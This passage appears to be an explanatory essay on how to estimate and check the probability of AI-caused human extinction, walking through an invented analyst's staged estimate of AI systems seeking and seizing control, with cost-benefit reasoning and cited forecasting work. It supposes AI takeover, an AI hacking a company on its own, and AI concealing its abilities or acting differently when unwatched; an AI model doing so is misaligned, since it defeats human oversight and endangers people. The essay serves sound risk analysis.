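Here e is the share of the danger that the precaution removes, and R is the average harm it causes. Three people who agree that p is 3%, C is 1 and L is 100 can still disagree about whether to act:

| Their view of the precaution | Benefit (p × e × L) | Cost (C + R) | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It removes all the danger | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| It removes a quarter of the danger | 0.75 | 1 | No |
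| It removes half, but causes harm worth 1 | 1.5 | 2 | No |

Reacting out of fear can do more harm than the original danger. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission expected the radiation to cause less than one case of cancer. But the public reaction helped to stop the construction of new nuclear plants in the US for 30 years, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein think air pollution from the coal and oil plants built instead did much more damage. With AI, New Humanist warns that frightened democracies could reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Still, a precaution that calms people has some value even if it barely reduces the danger. For example, residents may feel safer when they hear mounted police at night.

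Extremely large losses cause a different problem. Someone who counts all the people who could ever live might value humanity's survival at a trillion times the cost of a precaution. The probability threshold for acting would then be one in a trillion, and almost any story about how humanity might die out would pass it. If the loss is infinite, the threshold is zero. The simple formula would then support both pausing AI, because it might kill everyone, and speeding it up, because it might stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone.

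The solution is to count both the extinction risk an action removes and the extinction risk it adds. If a pause lowers the chance of extinction from AI by 1 percentage point and raises the chance from other causes by 0.2, the net benefit is 0.8 points. When L is enormous, the decision depends mostly on whether the net benefit is positive or negative, which can be very hard to know. Sunstein suggests that people who can't assign probabilities at all might do well to choose the option with the least bad worst case, but that doesn't help if the worst case is extinction either way.

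### Signs that alarm or reassurance has become a habit

The signs below apply to both sides. The last column shows what each one rests on.

| Sign | Habitual alarm | Habitual reassurance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate never moves | Still 20% after governments agree to strict limits | Still 0.1% after an AI hacks a company on its own | Rule of thumb |
| It moves only one way | Good news never lowers it | Bad news never raises it | Probability theory |
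| Every event confirms it | A quiet year means AI is concealing its abilities | An accident shows that the safeguards work | Probability theory |
| No stated evidence would change it | They can't name a result that would lower it | They can't name a result that would raise it | Rule of thumb |
| The number doesn't affect the decision | They want the same ban at 10% and at one in a million | They reject the same cheap test at both | Research, with mixed results |
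| Risk and usefulness get one answer | AI is deadly and useless | AI is useful, so it must be safe | Research that mostly replicated |
| Attention is one-sided | They look for threats and read unclear news as threatening | They avoid frightening information | Research on anxiety and health |
| One cost is missing | They never mention what precautions cost | They never mention what a disaster would cost | Rule of thumb |

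The research shows that people have these tendencies, but it doesn't show that the signs identify people whose estimates are wrong. The evidence on attention, for example, comes from studies of highly anxious people and of frightening health messages, so it may not apply to someone who reads about AI for a living.

The two signs based on probability theory are stronger in principle, because they point to a violation of Bayes' rule. But a short run of changes in the same direction may only reflect a year of bad or good news. An estimate that hasn't moved can also be reasonable. A researcher who predicted something like the July hack had already allowed for it, so they had little reason to raise their estimate when it happened.

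These signs are easier to claim than to demonstrate. Critics who say that worried researchers fit every event into an old story would need to name particular people and evidence that should have changed their estimates but didn't. Checking oneself is easier for people who kept a log, because they can look up what they wrote after the last unwelcome news.

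## A worked check of a 10% estimate

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at 10%. The analyst and their inputs are invented, so the result isn't evidence about the real risk. The check lowers the estimate in this example, but other inputs could have raised it.

### From 10% to 5.4%

The analyst first defines the outcome as AI systems killing every human by 5 December 2036 without anyone having ordered them to. They realize that their 10% also included terrorists using an obedient AI to design a virus, which now needs a separate estimate. Because the format of a question can change the answer, a colleague asks for the revised estimate in odds. The analyst says 11 to 1 against, which is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. The other 1.7 percentage points belong in the separate estimate and weren't a mistake.

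Next, the analyst writes out how humanity survives, to counter the effect of having mostly imagined extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways this could happen. The analyst estimates the chance that each one fails in the next ten years, assuming that the ones before it have failed:

- The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity (67% chance of failing).
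- Humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful (90%).
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity (40%).
- People reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals (30%).

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the estimate is 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 7.2%.

The analyst then checks their log for updates that came from the same source. They had raised the third number from 30% to 40% after reading two more accounts of a safety test they already knew about. Neither account contained anything new, so the analyst changes the number back to 30%, which lowers the estimate to 5.4%.

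### The fourth stage

The analyst can now turn these survival stories into an argument for extinction. It has four stages, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. AI systems become capable enough in time (0.6, which is the 67% multiplied by the 90%).
2. They try to take control (0.3).
3. They succeed (0.3).
4. Everyone dies before the deadline (0.4).

The product is 2.2%. The analyst already had the first three numbers, so the whole drop from 5.4% comes from the fourth. AI systems could take control and leave people alive, a possibility the survival stories left out. Cappelen and colleagues count a permanent loss of human autonomy as a failure to survive, which is reasonable for their question but too broad for a forecast of extinction.

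Leonard Dung, a philosopher who wrote a commentary on their paper, argues that people who list ways to survive will probably forget some, which makes their estimate of the risk too high. People who list the steps to a disaster will probably forget other routes to it, which makes their estimate too low. Dung therefore recommends using both methods and treating the results as an upper and a lower limit. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Here the lower limit is 2.2% and the upper limit is 5.4%. The lower estimate leaves out, for example, the risk that an AI system starts a war by mistake without ever seeking control.

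The analyst also has to check that each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. They chose 0.3 for the third stage with today's world in mind, but a world where the first two stages hold is more dangerous. The analyst raises the probability to 0.5, and the estimate becomes 3.6%.

Someone else could reasonably keep the 0.3. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith expects that serious failures would probably lead to responses such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements. If early attempts to take control put governments on alert, later attempts might be less likely to succeed. The analyst has to decide which effect is stronger.

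Another check is to compare the product with a direct estimate of the overall risk. When superforecasters worked through Carlsmith's six stages in 2023, they put the overall risk at 1%, but their median answers for the stages multiply to only about 0.2%. Some of the gap may arise because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's product. The rest could be because the forecasters were too cautious about individual stages or didn't apply their stage estimates when they answered directly.

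### How wide the range is

The table shows the estimates that result from the lowest and highest inputs the analyst considers reasonable. The last row shows one set of inputs that would produce the original 10%.

| Inputs | Capable in time | Try to take control | Succeed | Everyone dies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.2% |
| Third stage raised | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.6% |
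| All low | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| All high | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Needed for 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 10% |

The high result is 80 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of four. If the inputs were independent, all four would be unlikely to be low together or high together, but they probably aren't independent. Someone who thinks AI is hard to control will tend to give high numbers for both the second and third stages.

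Carlsmith had the same difficulty. His low and high inputs gave about 1% and 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. Reviewers of his report also gave widely varying answers to his stages. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* put their answers into an interactive model. The median result was about 9%, and a curve fitted to the spread of answers implied that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%.

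The analyst should therefore report the range along with the 3.6%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses a die to show how a single number can hide what someone doesn't know. If you have seen three of the die's six sides and one has a star, you might estimate a 1 in 3 chance of rolling a star. But the actual chance is 1 in 6 if none of the hidden sides has a star, and 4 in 6 if they all do. Someone who had seen all six sides and counted two stars would also say 1 in 3, but with much better reason. The analyst's 3.6% is like the first estimate because it rests on incomplete information.

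### What the analyst would have to believe

The analyst still feels that 10% is right, so they check whether changing any one input could raise the 3.6% estimate to 10%. If AI systems were certain to become capable enough in time, the estimate would rise only to 6%. It would rise to 7.2% if success were certain, and to 9% if everyone were certain to die after a takeover. Only a change to the second stage could raise the estimate to 10% by itself, and that stage's probability would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.83.

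The last row of the table spreads the change over two stages. In this row, the analyst thinks capable systems are more likely than not to try to take control, and that an attempt would have a 70% chance of success. Together these give a 42% chance of a takeover once AI is capable enough, compared with 15% in the 3.6% version.

The analyst can defend 10%, but only by defending those two beliefs. Another article about how fast AI is improving wouldn't help much, because the first stage can't make up the difference. Evidence about what AI systems do when they think nobody is watching would be more useful. The check has shown that 10% doesn't follow from the inputs the analyst gave before seeing the result. It hasn't shown that 10% is wrong, since 10% is inside the range from 0.2% to 14%.

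### The same check on 0.01%

A sceptic puts the same risk at 0.01%. They accept the analyst's wording of the outcome, and when the colleague asks for odds they say 9,999 to 1 against, so their estimate doesn't change. They then write out how humanity might die by 2036. The story is less absurd than they expected, and they move to 1 in 3,000, or 0.03%. Checking their log, they find that they had halved their odds after reading two columns that repeated an argument they had already counted. Undoing this doubles their estimate to about 0.07%.

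The staged estimate is a stronger challenge to someone whose first answer was 0.01%. Even the low inputs in the table give 0.18%, which is 18 times as high. They could get 0.01% by giving each of four stages a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues make the equivalent point about survival. Someone who gives each of the four survival stories a 90% chance of working, if the earlier ones fail, ends up with a 0.01% risk, while 10% for each story gives a 66% risk. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% for each too optimistic, given the problems with every story.

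The sceptic can still work backwards to 0.01% by changing one input and keeping the other low ones. They could give AI only a 2% chance of becoming capable enough in time, but that would need a strong argument, since most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Or they could put the chance that everyone dies after a takeover at about 1%. This is easier to defend, because an AI system that had taken control might have no reason to hunt down people on remote islands by 2036. But the 0.01% would then be an estimate of extinction only, so the sceptic couldn't use it to dismiss the chance of a takeover, which is 0.9% on their own inputs.

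### Does the decision change?

Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 1%. The analyst should take it whether the risk is 3% or 10%, so they didn't need to settle which estimate is right to make this decision. The sceptic, whose estimates are 0.01% and 0.18%, should decline it in either case.

The answer is different for a precaution with a 4% threshold, which is worth taking at 10% but not at 3%. That decision depends heavily on the two beliefs behind the 10%.

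Aryeh Englander, who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about AI policy, would start with the decision. He has described a procedure for estimating p(doom) that draws on probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts divide a possible disaster into the events that could lead to it and estimate each one. It has five steps:

1. Decide which probabilities would change the decision.
2. Find a plausible range for the risk from expert judgments, models and other data.
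3. Stop if the whole range leads to the same decision. Otherwise, consider whether more analysis is worth the cost.
4. Break the problem into smaller questions and put each one to people who know that subject.
5. Repeat this for any smaller question whose answer could still change the decision.

In Englander's example, the decision changes only at 10% and at 90%. If every plausible estimate lies between those values, a more precise estimate would not change the decision.

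The analyst's range of 0.2% to 14% includes the 1% threshold, so under Englander's procedure the analyst would continue to the fourth step and look for the input most likely to bring the estimate below 1%. For example, if the other inputs in the 3.6% version stayed the same, the chance that capable systems try to take control would have to fall from 30% to about 8%. Research that could plausibly show that the chance is this low would be worth paying for.

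Starting with the decision saves work and makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the estimate. But Englander's procedure isn't designed to find out why a person's estimate is too high or too low. If the experts in the second step all heard the same argument from the same source, averaging their answers won't correct for it. He also says choosing the thresholds is much harder than using them. It makes sense to set the threshold first, as he suggests, and then check the estimate for bias only if the plausible range includes the threshold.

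### Getting the number you wanted

Anyone who already prefers a number can use these checks to reach it. The easiest way is to choose the number of stages. Someone who gives every stage a 50% chance gets 6% with four stages and 0.4% with eight, even with the same evidence.

The trick also works in the other direction. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the alignment researcher Max Harms divides the next hundred years into single years. A 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year sounds modest, but it compounds to a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. Our analyst could apply the same yearly figure to ten years and get a 9.6% risk, almost exactly the number they started with.

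A less obvious way is to keep revising until the answer feels right. The analyst raised the third stage after seeing 2.2%. Someone who wanted a low estimate could have stopped there, and someone who wanted to get back to 10% could have found an equally good reason to raise the second stage too. Working backwards is especially easy to abuse, because a person can copy the inputs from the table's last row and present them as the reasons for their 10%.

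Carlsmith tried to guard against some of this by restating his argument with fewer stages, and again as an argument for survival, with matching probabilities. He doubted that it helped much, because he was already used to thinking in his original six stages. Restating the argument may work better for someone who hasn't seen the first version. The analyst and the sceptic could agree on the stages before either writes down a number, fill in their inputs separately, and record every later change, including the estimate just before it. If all of one person's changes move the result towards the number they started with, the other should ask for the reasons again.
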